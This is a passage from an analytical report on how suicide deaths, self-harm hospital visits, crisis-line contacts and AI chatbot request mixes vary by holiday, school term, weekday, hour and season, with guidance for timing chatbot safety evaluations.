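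Alcohol could explain why suicides are more common on some holidays and weekends. People drink more on New Year's Eve, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that connects weekend suicides with drinking in Colombia, Brazil and northern Finland. But they point out that weekend drinking is common in many countries, probably including some where suicides decrease at weekends. *Suicide rates around Chinese and western valentine's days in Taiwan* notes that holidays can also bring poor sleep, money worries and family conflict. In much of Europe, whatever lowers the risk at Christmas seems to outweigh these pressures.

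Several of these explanations may be right, for different people and different days. New Year's Day combines a symbolic fresh start, the end of the holidays and a night of drinking, so its high rate alone doesn't reveal which of them matters. None of the studies shows that a date causes anyone's death. If company explains the low rate at Christmas, people who are alone that day would not benefit, and they may be more likely than others to write to a chatbot.

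### Weak points in the data

Japan accounts for 1,130,219 of the 1.7 million deaths, or 66 percent, so the evidence is less global than the total makes it look. Lee and colleagues estimated each country separately before pooling, so Japan does not dominate the other results, but estimates from small samples are imprecise. Chile's data come from one city over seven years. At its average rate, about 13 people would have died by suicide on those seven New Year's Days, so a relative risk of 1.93 corresponds to roughly 12 additional deaths. With so few deaths, the interval is wide, from 1.31 to 2.85.

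Seven other countries also contributed only one city each, and most of the data come from urban areas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Mondays and New Year's Day have a higher risk of suicide* (2024), psychiatrist Enrique Baca García estimated that the study covers only about 4 percent of the world's suicides in the period and warned that suicide statistics are not very reliable.

The main US results come from 84,684 deaths between 2001 and 2006, because the US later stopped publishing exact dates of death for privacy reasons. Lee and colleagues ran an additional check with US data from 1999 to 2019, but the estimates in the paper itself predate chatbots, smartphones and widespread remote work. Even for those years, studies disagree somewhat about the weekly peak. Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues cite a US study covering 2000 to 2004 in which suicides peaked on Wednesdays, which Lee and colleagues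 use as their reference day.

If the authorities record some weekend deaths as Monday deaths, Monday's count will be too high. Lee and colleagues simulated this error, and their results held when less than 10 percent of Monday deaths had the wrong date. At 20 percent, the Monday peak faded in the overall result and in several countries in Central America and Asia, where the Monday relative risk had already been below 1.1.

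Late recording is unlikely to explain much of the Monday peak in Austria and Switzerland. If it had created the peak, the peak should have moved to Tuesday on long weekends, when offices were closed on Monday, but it didn't. Late recording could still explain the peak in places where the effect is small and the records are worse. On New Year's Day, holiday closures would tend to make the recorded dates of death later, so late recording should make that day's peak look smaller.

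### Why a single "holiday" label would mislead

The death records suggest that evaluators could miss the most important days if they only compare conversations on holidays with those on ordinary days. England normally has eight public holidays a year. In Cavanagh and colleagues' data, suicides were about 0.73 times the daily average on Christmas Day and 1.40 times on New Year's Day. If the other six holidays had the relative risk of 0.80 that Lee and colleagues estimate for the UK, the average for all eight would be 0.87. Holidays as a group would look safer than ordinary days, even though New Year's Day has the highest rate of the year.

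Combining countries creates the same problem on a single date. Suppose three quarters of a chatbot's users live where the risk falls by 20 percent on Christmas Day, and the rest live where it rises by 60 percent. If both groups have the same risk on ordinary days, the average doesn't change. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that Christmas makes no difference, and miss the 60 percent increase for a quarter of the users.

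The label would also miss the days around a holiday. Lee and colleagues found that in many countries the risk fell on other national holidays and on the day or two before them, then rose in the day or two afterwards. Treating the day after a holiday as ordinary would therefore put some higher-risk days in the reference group. Long weekends also need separate treatment. *Weather and Suicide* reports a link between long weekends and daily suicide counts in Colombia, but none between those counts and temperature or rainfall.

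Plöderl told Euronews (2024) that the weekday results probably have little relevance for clinicians, but that knowing which holidays carry a higher risk could help services prepare. It makes sense for chatbot evaluations to prioritize holidays over weekdays too. Evaluators should record each conversation's local date, country and number of days before or after a holiday, and should combine holidays only when there is evidence that they have similar effects.

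## Choosing a measure closer to chatbot users: young people, self-harm and crisis contacts

*Suicide Prevention* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites estimates that 14.3 million adults and 2.6 million adolescents in the US had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is about 340 people for each of the just over 49,000 suicide deaths in 2023. Most people who tell a chatbot about such thoughts will therefore never appear in records of suicide deaths. Men also make up a larger share of suicides than of hospital visits for self-harm. *Comparing times of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments* (McEvoy, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) reports that men accounted for 77 percent of Irish suicides in 2019, while women made 55 percent of hospital visits for self-harm.

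An evaluator can look for a closer match in reports of suicidal thoughts, hospital visits for self-harm, contacts with crisis services, or web searches. All of these depend on something besides distress. A survey includes only people who answer it, and people can contact a crisis line only if they know about it. A web search may come from a worried parent. Hospital records miss most self-harm. *Hospital admissions for stress-related presentations among school-aged adolescents* (Blackburn, Ajetunmobi and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 76 percent of adults had no contact with medical services after non-suicidal self-harm.

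### Youth suicide and the school calendar

Teenagers differ most from the seasonal pattern in the national death figures. *Back to school blues* (Hansen and Lang, 2011) found that youth suicides in the US fall sharply in months when school is out. The drop appeared among people aged 12 to 18, mainly in summer and less so in December. Economic conditions, weather and seasonal depression did not explain it. Among those aged 19 to 25, the rate stayed almost flat all year.

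Teenagers' risk is usually low in both summer and December, while adults' risk is low in December but high in summer. An evaluator who moved extra safeguards from Christmas to August because of the adult figures would therefore be adding them when teenagers' risk is usually low.

Something else about summer could still be responsible. Hansen, Sabia and Schaller tested this in *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (2024) by comparing counties where school starts at different times. They estimated start dates from the number of mobile phones detected at schools in August 2019 and combined them with death records from 1990 to 2019. In counties where school starts in early August, youth suicides rose that month. In counties where it starts in September, suicides were almost as low in August as in July, but the drop in June was smaller because many of those schools stay open until late June.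 The method assumes that counties kept similar calendars for 30 years, which school enrollment surveys support.

School holidays in Germany also fall on different dates in different places. *The perils of returning to school* estimates that these holidays reduce the probability of youth suicide by 16 percent. The reduction is about the same for autumn, Christmas, Easter and summer holidays, so warm weather can't explain it. The study also found a spike in youth suicide in the first two days after a holiday. A test that samples only the middle of term would miss those days.

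The choice of age group can hide the pattern. *Seasonal Spikes in Youth Suicide* (Wisconsin Office of Children's Mental Health, 2025) puts the US peak for ages 15 to 24 in October, followed by May, but that group combines pupils with adults who left school years ago. Comparisons can also mix the effects of season and day of the week. *Children's Risk of Suicide Increases on School Days* (Scientific American) reports that the child suicide rate between 2016 and 2019 was 62 percent higher on weekdays in school months than on summer weekends. Hansen and colleagues found that in-person schooling had no measurably stronger effect on weekday deaths than on weekend deaths.

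### Emergency visits by children and adolescents

Hospital visits for suicidal thoughts or attempts provide far more cases to study than suicide deaths. In 2019, the US suicide rate at ages 12 to 18 was about 7 per 100,000. Kim, Krause and Lane (2023), in *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, counted 964 visits and admissions a year per 100,000 people aged 10 to 18. Their data cover 73,123 events between 2016 and 2021 among members of large private health plans, so they exclude uninsured families. About three quarters of the events involved suicidal thoughts without a recorded attempt, which makes them closer than deaths to what a chatbot user might write about.

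Compared with January, the rate was 15 percent higher in April, 37 percent lower in July and 24 percent higher in October. October's rate was almost twice July's, or about 1.6 times July's for attempts alone. December's rate was close to the yearly average but 16 percent below November's.

*Seasonal Trends in Emergency Department Visits for Mental and Behavioral Health Conditions* (Radhakrishnan, Carey and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in data from 1,919 hospital facilities in 46 states. It compared each school semester with the summer before it. In fall 2018, weekly visits for suicidal thoughts or self-harm were 79 percent higher than in summer among children aged 10 to 14 and 53 percent higher among those aged 15 to 17. Visits rose every fall through 2022 and dipped briefly around the winter holidays.

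In the same data, these visits made up twice as large a share of all emergency visits by 10- to 14-year-olds in spring 2020 as they had the previous summer, but their weekly number was only 11 percent higher. Much of the increase in the share came from a fall in other visits. A drop in homework requests could distort a chatbot's figures in the same way.

Ireland's national self-harm register allows a direct comparison between age groups. McEvoy and colleagues analyzed 152,474 hospital visits between 2007 and 2019. Among adolescents aged 13 to 17, June, July and August each had just under 7 percent of the year's visits, and January had 9.5 percent. Among adults over 25, July was the highest month, at 9.2 percent. If adolescents and adults contributed equally to a chatbot's conversations about self-harm, and those conversations followed hospital visits, July would have 8.0 percent of the total,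 compared with 8.5 percent under an even spread. The two patterns would mostly cancel out, so an evaluator who didn't separate users by age would see very little of either.

English data are less specific. Blackburn and colleagues studied 305,491 emergency admissions for stress-related problems at ages 11 to 17. Depending on age and sex, weekly rates were 8 to 60 percent higher in term time than in holidays. Only 38 percent of these admissions were for mental health problems or self-harm, and 35 percent were for pain. Admissions for accidental injuries were also somewhat more common in term time, so stress may not account for the whole difference.

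### Less distress, or fewer adults to notice it?

Teachers and school counselors notice distress and send pupils for help, so hospital visits could fall when schools close even if pupils feel no better. Deaths don't depend on a referral, and they also fall in the holidays, so at least part of the change in risk is probably real. But the 16 percent reduction in deaths in Germany is much smaller than the swing in US emergency visits, so hospital data may exaggerate how much young people's distress falls in summer, although suicidal thoughts and deaths need not vary by the same amount.

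The pandemic allowed another test because schools closed in March instead of June. Hansen and colleagues found that US youth suicides fell by 25 percent in March 2020. They also found that a move from mostly closed to fully open schools was associated with 12 to 18 percent more youth suicides, but no clear change among people aged 19 to 25. They adjusted for COVID-19 deaths and for activity at bars and restaurants, which helps separate the effect of schooling from the rest of the lockdown. Kim and colleagues found that emergency visits for suicidality also reached their lowest point of 2020 in April and May, which are normally busy months.

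*COVID-19 Pandemic School Disruptions and Acute Mental Health in Children and Adolescents* (Davico, Marcotulli and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,014 psychiatric emergency visits in Italy and scored school closures separately from other restrictions. School opening was associated with 32 percent more visits for suicidal thoughts or attempts. Relative to all pediatric visits, the increase was 18 percent, but the paper gives two conflicting confidence intervals for that figure, one of which includes no change.

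Other pandemic studies suggest the opposite. *School Closures and ED Visits for Suicidality in Youths* (Dvir, Ryan and Lee, 2023) compared Massachusetts, where most teaching stayed remote until May 2021, with Texas, where schools had largely reopened by November 2020. Emergency visits among 12- to 17-year-olds rose relative to those among 18- to 25-year-olds in both states, but more in Massachusetts. Because the study compared only two states, many other differences between them could explain this. Visits in Massachusetts also stayed high the following school year, averaging 189 a month across both age groups, up from 176 the year before.

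*Emergency presentations following youth suicide attempts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports more visits after suicide attempts in Austria when restrictions were tighter. It also notes that researchers have attributed the fall in psychiatric emergencies early in the pandemic to people avoiding hospitals. Surveys avoid that problem because they don't depend on people going to a hospital. *Impact of COVID-19 school learning model on mental health*, a study of US high school students, found relative increases in several harmful behaviors and experiences where in-person teaching resumed in fall 2020, mainly among boys. Some suicide-related outcomes rose regardless of how students were taught.

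These results conflict partly because a long pandemic closure is very different from a summer holiday. The staggered school dates in ordinary years are better evidence for an evaluator because they show that young people's risk follows local term dates, though nobody has established which part of school life is responsible.

### Christmas, New Year's Day and Mondays

Hospital visits for self-harm usually decrease around Christmas. In *Variation in deliberate self-harm around Christmas and New Year*, Bergen and Hawton (2007) analyzed 31,369 episodes seen at an Oxford hospital between 1976 and 2003. On each day from 19 to 26 December except the 23rd, there were 30 to 40 percent fewer episodes than expected for the weekday, month and year. Among people under 25, the reduction reached 60 percent on several days. Episodes did not rise significantly over the next 11 days, so there was no sign that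 people had just postponed harming themselves.

On New Year's Day, however, episodes doubled among people with relationship problems and rose to 3.5 times the expected number among people who had been drinking but did not chronically misuse alcohol. In Ireland, the increase was large enough to appear in the national total. According to the National Suicide Research Foundation's *The Impact of Alcohol on Self-Harm on Public Holidays* (2016), hospitals recorded an average of 56 self-harm visits on New Year's Day and 42 on St Patrick's Day between 2007 and 2013, compared with 32 on an average day. Alcohol was involved in 46 percent of visits on public holidays and 39 percent on other days.

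The Christmas fall isn't universal. BestBETs, a collection of evidence summaries for emergency doctors, reports that self-harm admissions among women in Edinburgh fell by about 20 percent in the four weeks before New Year and rose by 11 percent in the week after. Men's admissions didn't change. In *Who is afraid of Christmas?*, Schneider, Liwinski and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results for self-harm, but consistently fewer psychiatric emergencies at Christmas. At their own clinic in Basel, emergency admissions were 25 percent lower at Christmas and 21 percent lower at Easter. Some people probably put off going to hospital on a holiday, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because suicide deaths don't depend on that decision and also fall at Christmas in much of Europe.

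Weekly patterns also depend on age. Among Irish adolescents, 17.6 percent of self-harm visits were on Mondays and 11.7 percent on Saturdays. Visits by young adults aged 18 to 25 peaked on Sundays, at 17.2 percent, and adults' visits were spread more evenly. At one Madrid hospital, Hernández-Calle and Bravo-Ortiz (2021, *Weekly and monthly patterns in suicide-related emergency care visits*) found 2.5 suicide-related visits per day on weekdays and 1.8 at weekends. They also found peaks in February and September, but there were only about 70 visits a month, so chance could easily change which months rank highest.

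In Ireland, young people's self-harm visits to hospital were concentrated in the late evening and the early hours. Adolescents made 28 percent of their visits between 8 p.m. and midnight, and young adults made 23 percent of theirs between midnight and 4 a.m., compared with the 17 percent expected for any four hours if visits were spread evenly. The usual summary, that 79 percent of self-harm visits took place outside office hours, understates this pattern because evenings, nights and weekends make up 76 percent of the week. On Irish public holidays, visits were especially likely between midnight and 9 a.m., according to *Time of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments*. The hospital records the time of arrival, so any chatbot conversation before the visit would have happened earlier than these times.

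### Suicidal thoughts in winter and at night

Suicidal thoughts may peak at a different time of year from suicide deaths. Freichel and O'Shea (2023), in *Suicidality and mood*, used answers from 10,448 people in the US, UK and Canada who visited a research website between 2012 and 2018 and chose a task about self-harm. Most were young and female. The desire to die was strongest in December and weakest in June, although the researchers had expected it to peak in spring or early summer, as suicide deaths do.

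The difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among people who had previously attempted suicide, it was slightly more than a third. The seasonal pattern was statistically clear only in that group and in the sample as a whole. The day of the week made little difference, but the desire to die and negative mood both peaked between 4 and 5 a.m.

Each person answered once, so the results compare different visitors rather than track the same people over time. Someone who opens a self-harm task at 4 a.m. may be worse off than the average visitor for reasons unrelated to the hour. The share of visitors with a history of self-harm was similar across months and hours, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Studies of the general population disagree about how mood varies over the day. *Temporal Patterns of Engagement and Sentiment in a Suicide Prevention Mobile App*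 cites research that found students' mood was worst around midnight, and other research that found healthy adults felt best in the evening.

Freichel and O'Shea suggest that worsening suicidal thoughts in winter may lead to the rise in suicides three or four months later. Testing this would require following the same people through the year. If they are right, evaluators should expect conversations about wanting to die to peak well before suicides do.

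### Crisis lines, online chats and searches

Crisis contacts resemble chatbot conversations more than hospital visits do, because the person has chosen to tell someone. The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis service, answers calls, texts and online chats. But only an estimated 2.4 percent of people had ever used it by the end of 2024, according to *988 Contacted More Than 16 Million Times*, so its data leave out most of the population. Its statistics also count contacts rather than people. In Minnesota, for example, someone who contacts the state's centers several times is counted each time, according to the state's Department of Health.

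Growth in total contacts hides any seasonal pattern. In GAO's monthly figures, contacts rose by 90 percent between July 2022, when the 988 number launched, and September 2025. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports that suicide deaths fell slightly in 2024, so the growth can't be due only to more people being in danger. Publicity is a more likely cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 8 percent of US adults could recall the number in January 2023 and 12 percent in August 2025.

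There is no sign of a December surge. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, the number of contacts per day in December was within 1.5 percent of November's. Monthly totals make a large month-long increase unlikely, but they can't show whether contacts rise on Christmas Day or at night.

Online chats may drop in summer. Between May and August, the number of chats fell by 18 percent in 2023, 22 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025, while calls rose slightly each year. This would fit the school calendar if people who use the chat are younger than callers. But three summers are not much evidence, and the service changed during that time, including the closure of its specialized line for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025. Chats also jumped from 46,749 in August 2024 to 83,473 in September, but they then stayed high, so a back-to-school effect probably doesn't explain the jump.

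A digital peer-support service offers an even closer comparison, because its users type to someone they don't know. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* covers 449,946 visits to such a service. The number of conversations in which users disclosed active suicidal thoughts peaked in December, at 585, but their share of all chats peaked in June. For passive thoughts, such as wishing not to be alive, the number peaked in July and the share in January. An evaluator could therefore identify either winter or summer as the worst period, depending on whether they used the number or the share.

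Web searches can reveal concerns that people never bring to a service, but they don't show who has those concerns. Hansen and colleagues used Google searches related to bullying, including "My child is bullied", a phrase that probably comes mostly from parents. Before the pandemic, these searches fell in summer, and they also fell in March 2020 when schools closed. A return to in-person teaching was associated with about twice as many searches for school bullying. This supports bullying as one explanation for the school-year pattern, but it is weak evidence of when a teenager would write to a chatbot about suicide.

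### Low deaths and high distress at the holidays

Freichel and O'Shea's results suggest that suicide deaths and suicidal thoughts move in opposite directions in December. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier review that found worse mood around Christmas but less use of psychiatric emergency services. Deaths and suicidal thoughts can diverge because the two measures capture different people, and most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them.

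The evidence that distress is generally high at Christmas is weaker. In a 2019 British survey, 26 percent of people said the Christmas period was bad for their mental health, but 36 percent said it was good. In Oxford, even patients with social isolation problems had 60 percent fewer self-harm episodes before Christmas. The December peak in the desire to die covers a whole month, so it could come from winter rather than the holiday. It is reasonable to expect some people to feel much worse at Christmas while the average person feels no worse or slightly better.

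A chatbot could also receive more messages from people in distress because other help is closed, even if the amount of distress hasn't changed. To test for this, an evaluator can compare places on the same date, some with schools and clinics open and others with them closed. National publicity would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be harder to attribute to a news story or an advertising campaign. The difference could still come from other effects of the holiday, so the evaluator could also check whether contacts rise when a clinic closes on an ordinary working day.

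For a chatbot with many teenage users, the best starting point is emergency visits broken down by age, tracked by local school dates instead of calendar months. For adults, no substitute for the death records is as good. Evaluators should check any expected pattern against data from text-based crisis services and give night hours at least as much attention as holidays.

| Population | Measure | High period | Low period | Strength of evidence |
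|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ages 12–18 | Suicide deaths | School months | Summer and, less so, December | Strong: 30 years of records, and timing follows local school dates |
| US, ages 10–18 | Emergency visits and admissions for suicidality | April, October and November | June to August | Strong for timing, weaker for the size of the change in distress |
| Ireland, ages 13–17 | Hospital visits for self-harm | January, March, Mondays | June to August, December, Saturdays | Strong: national register over 13 years |
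| Ireland, over 25 | Hospital visits for self-harm | July, slightly | None marked | Strong evidence of a small effect |
| Oxford, all ages | Hospital visits for self-harm around Christmas | New Year's Day in some groups only | 19–26 December, except the 23rd | Moderate: 28 years, but one hospital and no data after 2003 |
| Ireland, all ages | Hospital visits for self-harm on public holidays | New Year's Day, St Patrick's Day | None reported | Moderate: consistent over seven years |
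| Online volunteers in the US, UK and Canada | Desire to die | December, 4–5 a.m. | June, afternoon and evening | Limited: self-selected, each person answered once |
| US, all ages | All 988 contacts | None clear | None clear | Limited: rapid growth hides small effects |
| US, all ages | 988 online chats | Around May | August | Limited: three summers, with changes to the service |
| Users of a peer-support service | Disclosures of active suicidal thoughts | December by number, June by share | Not reported | Weak: the answer depends on the measure |
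| US | Google searches about bullying | School months | Summer | Moderate for bullying, weak for suicidality |

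## Measuring how requests to AI systems change by hour, weekday and season

Hospital visits and crisis contacts help show when people are in distress, but a chatbot's mix of requests also depends on its other users. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they rely on AI companies to run automated classifiers over samples of conversations and publish the totals. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, and *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

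### Weekdays and weekends

Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each drew on seven days of conversations. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day so it could study daily and hourly patterns. The report's "Cadences" chapter says that personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a version of Claude that carries out longer tasks. At weekends, users moved from business emails, marketing copy and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The shift was largest in high-income countries.

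Anthropic gives shares rather than daily totals, so its figures don't show how much of the weekend rise in personal use comes from office workers logging off. If the number of personal conversations stayed the same and all other conversations fell by about 45 percent, the personal share would rise from 35 percent to just under half. Whatever the cause, a type of personal request that made up the same fraction of personal conversations all week would have about 1.4 times as large a share of total traffic at weekends as on weekdays. Anthropic gives no separate figure for emotional support.

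Personal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, rises similarly at weekends, but from a lower starting point. Programmers also ask it less about data storage and debugging at weekends, and more about games and automated trading.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a similar weekly rhythm in Copilot a year earlier. They sampled about 144,000 conversations a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, 37.5 million in total, and left out business and educational accounts. A classifier assigned each conversation one of about 30 topics. In August, programming was more common than gaming on weekdays and less common at weekends, so consistently that the researchers could identify weekdays from these two topics.

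However, the Copilot study reports only the rank of each topic, from most to least common. Ranks can exaggerate a small change or hide a large one. If one topic has 3.1 percent of conversations and the next has 3.0 percent, a tiny change can reverse their order. A topic that already ranks first could double its share and still rank first. The ranks therefore show when topics become more or less common relative to each other, but an evaluator can't use them to calculate a failure rate.

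### Hours of the day

Claude's users ask for news most often at 7 a.m. local time and for help with business correspondence at 10 or 11 a.m. Recipe requests at 6 p.m. are 2.3 times as frequent as on average. Requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m., and Freichel and O'Shea found that the desire to die among visitors to a research website was strongest at about the same time. This is a reason to include those hours in a sample, though it doesn't mean the people asking about sleep are suicidal.

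On desktop, Copilot's users asked about work and careers more than anything else between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy rose in rank during the night and stayed high until dawn. Health was the top topic on phones at every hour.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people turn from doing things to reflecting on them as the night goes on, but the people awake at 3 a.m. may differ from those who write at noon. *It's About Time* analyzes separate conversations and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. There is some evidence that the users differ. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports more late-night use among people with more depressive symptoms, though the reason is unclear.

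Low traffic at night also makes shares hard to interpret. Suppose total traffic at 5 a.m. is a fifth of its hourly average, and requests for sleep advice are half their average. Sleep advice would then have 2.5 times its usual share of requests, even though fewer people than usual were asking for it.

The mix of users within a category of request can also change. When people use Claude for work at night or on weekends, their tasks more often belong to highly paid occupations, such as marketing manager or programmer. This remained true when Anthropic excluded computing and mathematical jobs. The people who seek emotional support could also differ by hour or day, but none of these studies tests that.

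### Tax deadlines and Valentine's Day

Some changes last only a day or two. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions made up eight times as large a share of Claude conversations as on an average day in May. Their share was about the same on 15 April and fell sharply on 16 April. User growth can't explain a rise that disappears the day after a deadline.

On Copilot, conversations about personal growth and wellness became more common in the days before Valentine's Day 2025, and relationship conversations spiked on the day itself. The wellness category includes self-improvement and self-help as well as mental health, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that more people were in distress. The relationship category covers family as well as dating, and a request for help with a love letter counts the same as a message about a painful breakup. Yeh and colleagues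 found no reliable change in suicide deaths on Valentine's Day, so the spike in conversations is poor evidence that the danger to users changed.

### School terms and holidays

Students have the clearest seasonal effect on the request mix. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), people in the US send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about schoolwork at the busiest times of the school year. In summer the number stays above 180 million a week, about 39 percent of the peak. The average difference between term and summer is probably smaller, because the 460 million figure covers only the busiest weeks. OpenAI gives few details of its method, and the report also promotes ChatGPT in education.

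The messages come from people of all ages. People aged 18 to 21 sent about 30 percent of them, and OpenAI gives no figure for children. A fall in schoolwork messages doesn't show that students have stopped using the chatbot. Someone who no longer needs help with algebra in June may still write about a breakup. If schoolwork made up a fifth of US messages at its peak and then fell by 61 percent while the number of other messages stayed constant, every other kind of message would have about 1.14 times its previous share.

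Schoolwork picks up on Sunday evenings before classes resume, so Saturday and Sunday evenings may have quite different mixes of requests. A single "weekend" category would hide that difference.

The best evidence on how school holidays affect Claude use comes from two one-week samples. In its March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared 5–12 February with a week in the previous November, which its dataset notes give as 13–20 November 2025. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on the claude.ai website and app, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Both samples run from a Thursday to a Thursday and contain one weekend, so differences between weekdays and weekends don't explain these changes.

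But by February, Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Super Bowl advertisements had brought in many first-time users. Among the newest users, 44 percent of conversations were personal, compared with 38 percent among people who had signed up a year earlier. Without more information, nobody could tell whether coursework fell because students were on holiday or because new users had joined.

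According to a footnote in the same report, coursework's share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where classes were in session. If growth and the new model affected both groups of countries equally, the break accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

School breaks account for less of the worldwide decline, about 2 of the 7 points on these figures. For declines of 12 points in countries on break and 5 points in the others to average 7, about two sevenths of the conversations must have come from countries on break. The extra 7-point decline in those countries therefore lowers the total by 2 points. The other 5 points have another cause. Part of that remainder could still be seasonal, because students in many countries have more essays and exams in late November than in early February.

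Personal use rose as a share of the total partly because coursework fell. If coursework had shrunk to 12 percent of the total and the number of other conversations had stayed the same, personal use would have risen from 35 to 38 percent. The other 4 points came from more personal conversations or fewer work conversations, and the new users are a plausible cause.

Copilot's rankings also fit the school calendar. Topics related to schoolwork, including science and language learning, became less common in the summer of 2025, and entertainment became more common. But some of the change over the year was a lasting trend. Programming was much less common in September than in January, while society, culture and history were more common. Costa-Gomes and colleagues attribute this partly to new habits and partly to new users who were less technical.

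### The claim that ChatGPT use collapses in summer

In August 2025, Futurism reported a steep drop in ChatGPT queries when schools closed for the summer. The evidence came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models from different companies. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's customers averaged 79.6 billion tokens a day with OpenAI's models in May and 36.7 billion in June. Use peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May, during exam season.

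The story spread quickly. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) repeated the figures as a measure of ChatGPT use. In September, TechRadar presented a rise to 78.3 billion tokens on the 18th as a sign that students had returned.

OpenRouter doesn't measure use of ChatGPT, however. A question that a student types into the ChatGPT app goes directly to OpenAI. OpenRouter handles only the requests that its own customers send to OpenAI's models, often from software they have built. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, describe programming and roleplay as especially common uses of the service. They had no access to the text of the requests, and their task labels, which start only in May 2025, can't show whether homework was a large part of traffic earlier in the school year.

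Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people are asking questions, because one company that runs thousands of long documents through a model can use more tokens than a whole school. Usage fell by 42.9 billion tokens a day from May to June. If a homework conversation used 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, students would need to have had 21 million fewer conversations a day to cause that fall. OpenRouter had about 2.5 million users, so that would be eight or nine fewer homework conversations per user every day.

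A burst of automated work is a more likely explanation. In an online discussion of OpenRouter's chart, one commenter pointed out that the May spike came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that OpenRouter's customers used very little outside that spike and a short period in March. A single large customer could cause such a spike by starting a project and finishing it a few weeks later. The news reports don't identify the customers, so this is an inference. The weekend dips that Futurism noticed don't help settle the question, because business software is also busier on weekdays.

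The September rise involved other models. According to Red Hot Cyber, GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 26.9 billion tokens on 18 September and GPT-5 for 18.7 billion. Together they made up 58 percent of the day's total. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 only in August, so some of the increase may have come from customers trying it.

Futurism also cites a Rutgers University study of 10,000 ChatGPT prompts, in which students' use closely followed their school calendar and fell during spring break and summer. This agrees with OpenAI's figures on schoolwork. But a study of students can't show what share of all ChatGPT users are students. The evidence supports a large drop in schoolwork use over the summer, but gives no good reason to believe that total use of ChatGPT halves.

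### Separating the calendar from growth

People were debating a summer slump in AI use in 2023. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that people tend to use work and school apps less in summer and at weekends, and leisure apps more. Rapid growth can hide a seasonal dip. Suppose a service grows by 5 percent a month, and one kind of request is 10 percent less common in July than it would otherwise be. Growth from May to July adds 10.25 percent, so the number of these requests falls by less than 1 percent over those two months.

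An analyst can recover the dip by comparing July with earlier and later months. Suppose May has 100 requests, July has 99.2 and September has 121.6. Steady growth of 5 percent a month from May to September would put July at 110.25, and 99.2 is 10 percent below that. This method works only if growth is steady. A product launch in August would raise September's figure and make July look too low, which is another reason to compare several years.

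Growth matters much less for short cycles. At 5 percent a month, traffic grows by less than 1 percent between a Wednesday and the following Saturday, far too little to explain the weekend change in Claude's traffic. A company can also observe the weekly pattern 52 times a year, but December only once.

Staggered school holidays allow a better comparison, as they did in the studies of youth suicide. With daily data, an analyst can extend Anthropic's comparison of countries on break and in term. If *N* is the number of requests of one kind in country *c* on day *t*, a simple model is

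log *N*(*c*, *t*) = country(*c*) + date(*t*) + *b* × break(*c*, *t*).

The country part accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as population. The date part accounts for anything that affects all countries on the same day, such as worldwide growth, a new model or a major news story. The value of break(*c*, *t*) is 1 when schools are closed and 0 when they are open, so *b* measures the effect of closure. If *b* is −0.5, closing schools multiplies the number of requests by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, a fall of 39 percent.

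The model is valid only if requests would have changed in the same way in each country without the holiday, which is doubtful when a service is spreading faster in some countries than in others. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people aged 35 and over increased their share of ChatGPT messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, well above the average across countries. An analyst can test the assumption by running the model on weeks when no schools were closed, treating some countries as if they had a holiday. If the model still shows an effect, requests were already changing differently across the countries.

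The estimated effect of a school break also depends on whether falls are compared in percentage points or as proportions. Suppose coursework fell from 15 to 10 percent of conversations in countries where schools were open, and from 30 to 18 percent where they were closed. The second group's share fell by 7 more points. But the first group lost a third of its coursework share, and the same proportional loss would have taken the second group from 30 to 20 percent, so the break would account for only 2 points. Anthropic's estimate depends on this choice, and its footnote gives the falls without the starting shares needed to compare them as proportions.

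How often a company samples also affects what it can detect. A week of conversations that included 14 and 15 April would contain about three times the usual share of tax questions, even if the other five days were normal. A week in May would miss the surge. Many causes could explain the difference between those two samples. Daily samples show when a change began and ended, so an analyst can check whether it coincided with a holiday or an advertising campaign.

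To compare seasons, a company should run one classifier on both periods and keep the same products in the sample. If traffic were equal every day, personal use would have averaged about 39 percent over a week in the spring 2026 data, compared with 42 percent in February. The difference may not be seasonal, because between the two reports Anthropic changed how it collected the data and began to include Cowork.

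Outside researchers can now make some of these comparisons using the monthly figures on ChatGPT use that OpenAI publishes for download in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The figures run from July 2024 to September 2026, although some series begin later. They include two Decembers and up to three Septembers, which is enough to check whether a seasonal difference has repeated, but not to measure how much it varies from year to year. Monthly figures also can't show what happened on a particular day.

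### How firm the evidence is

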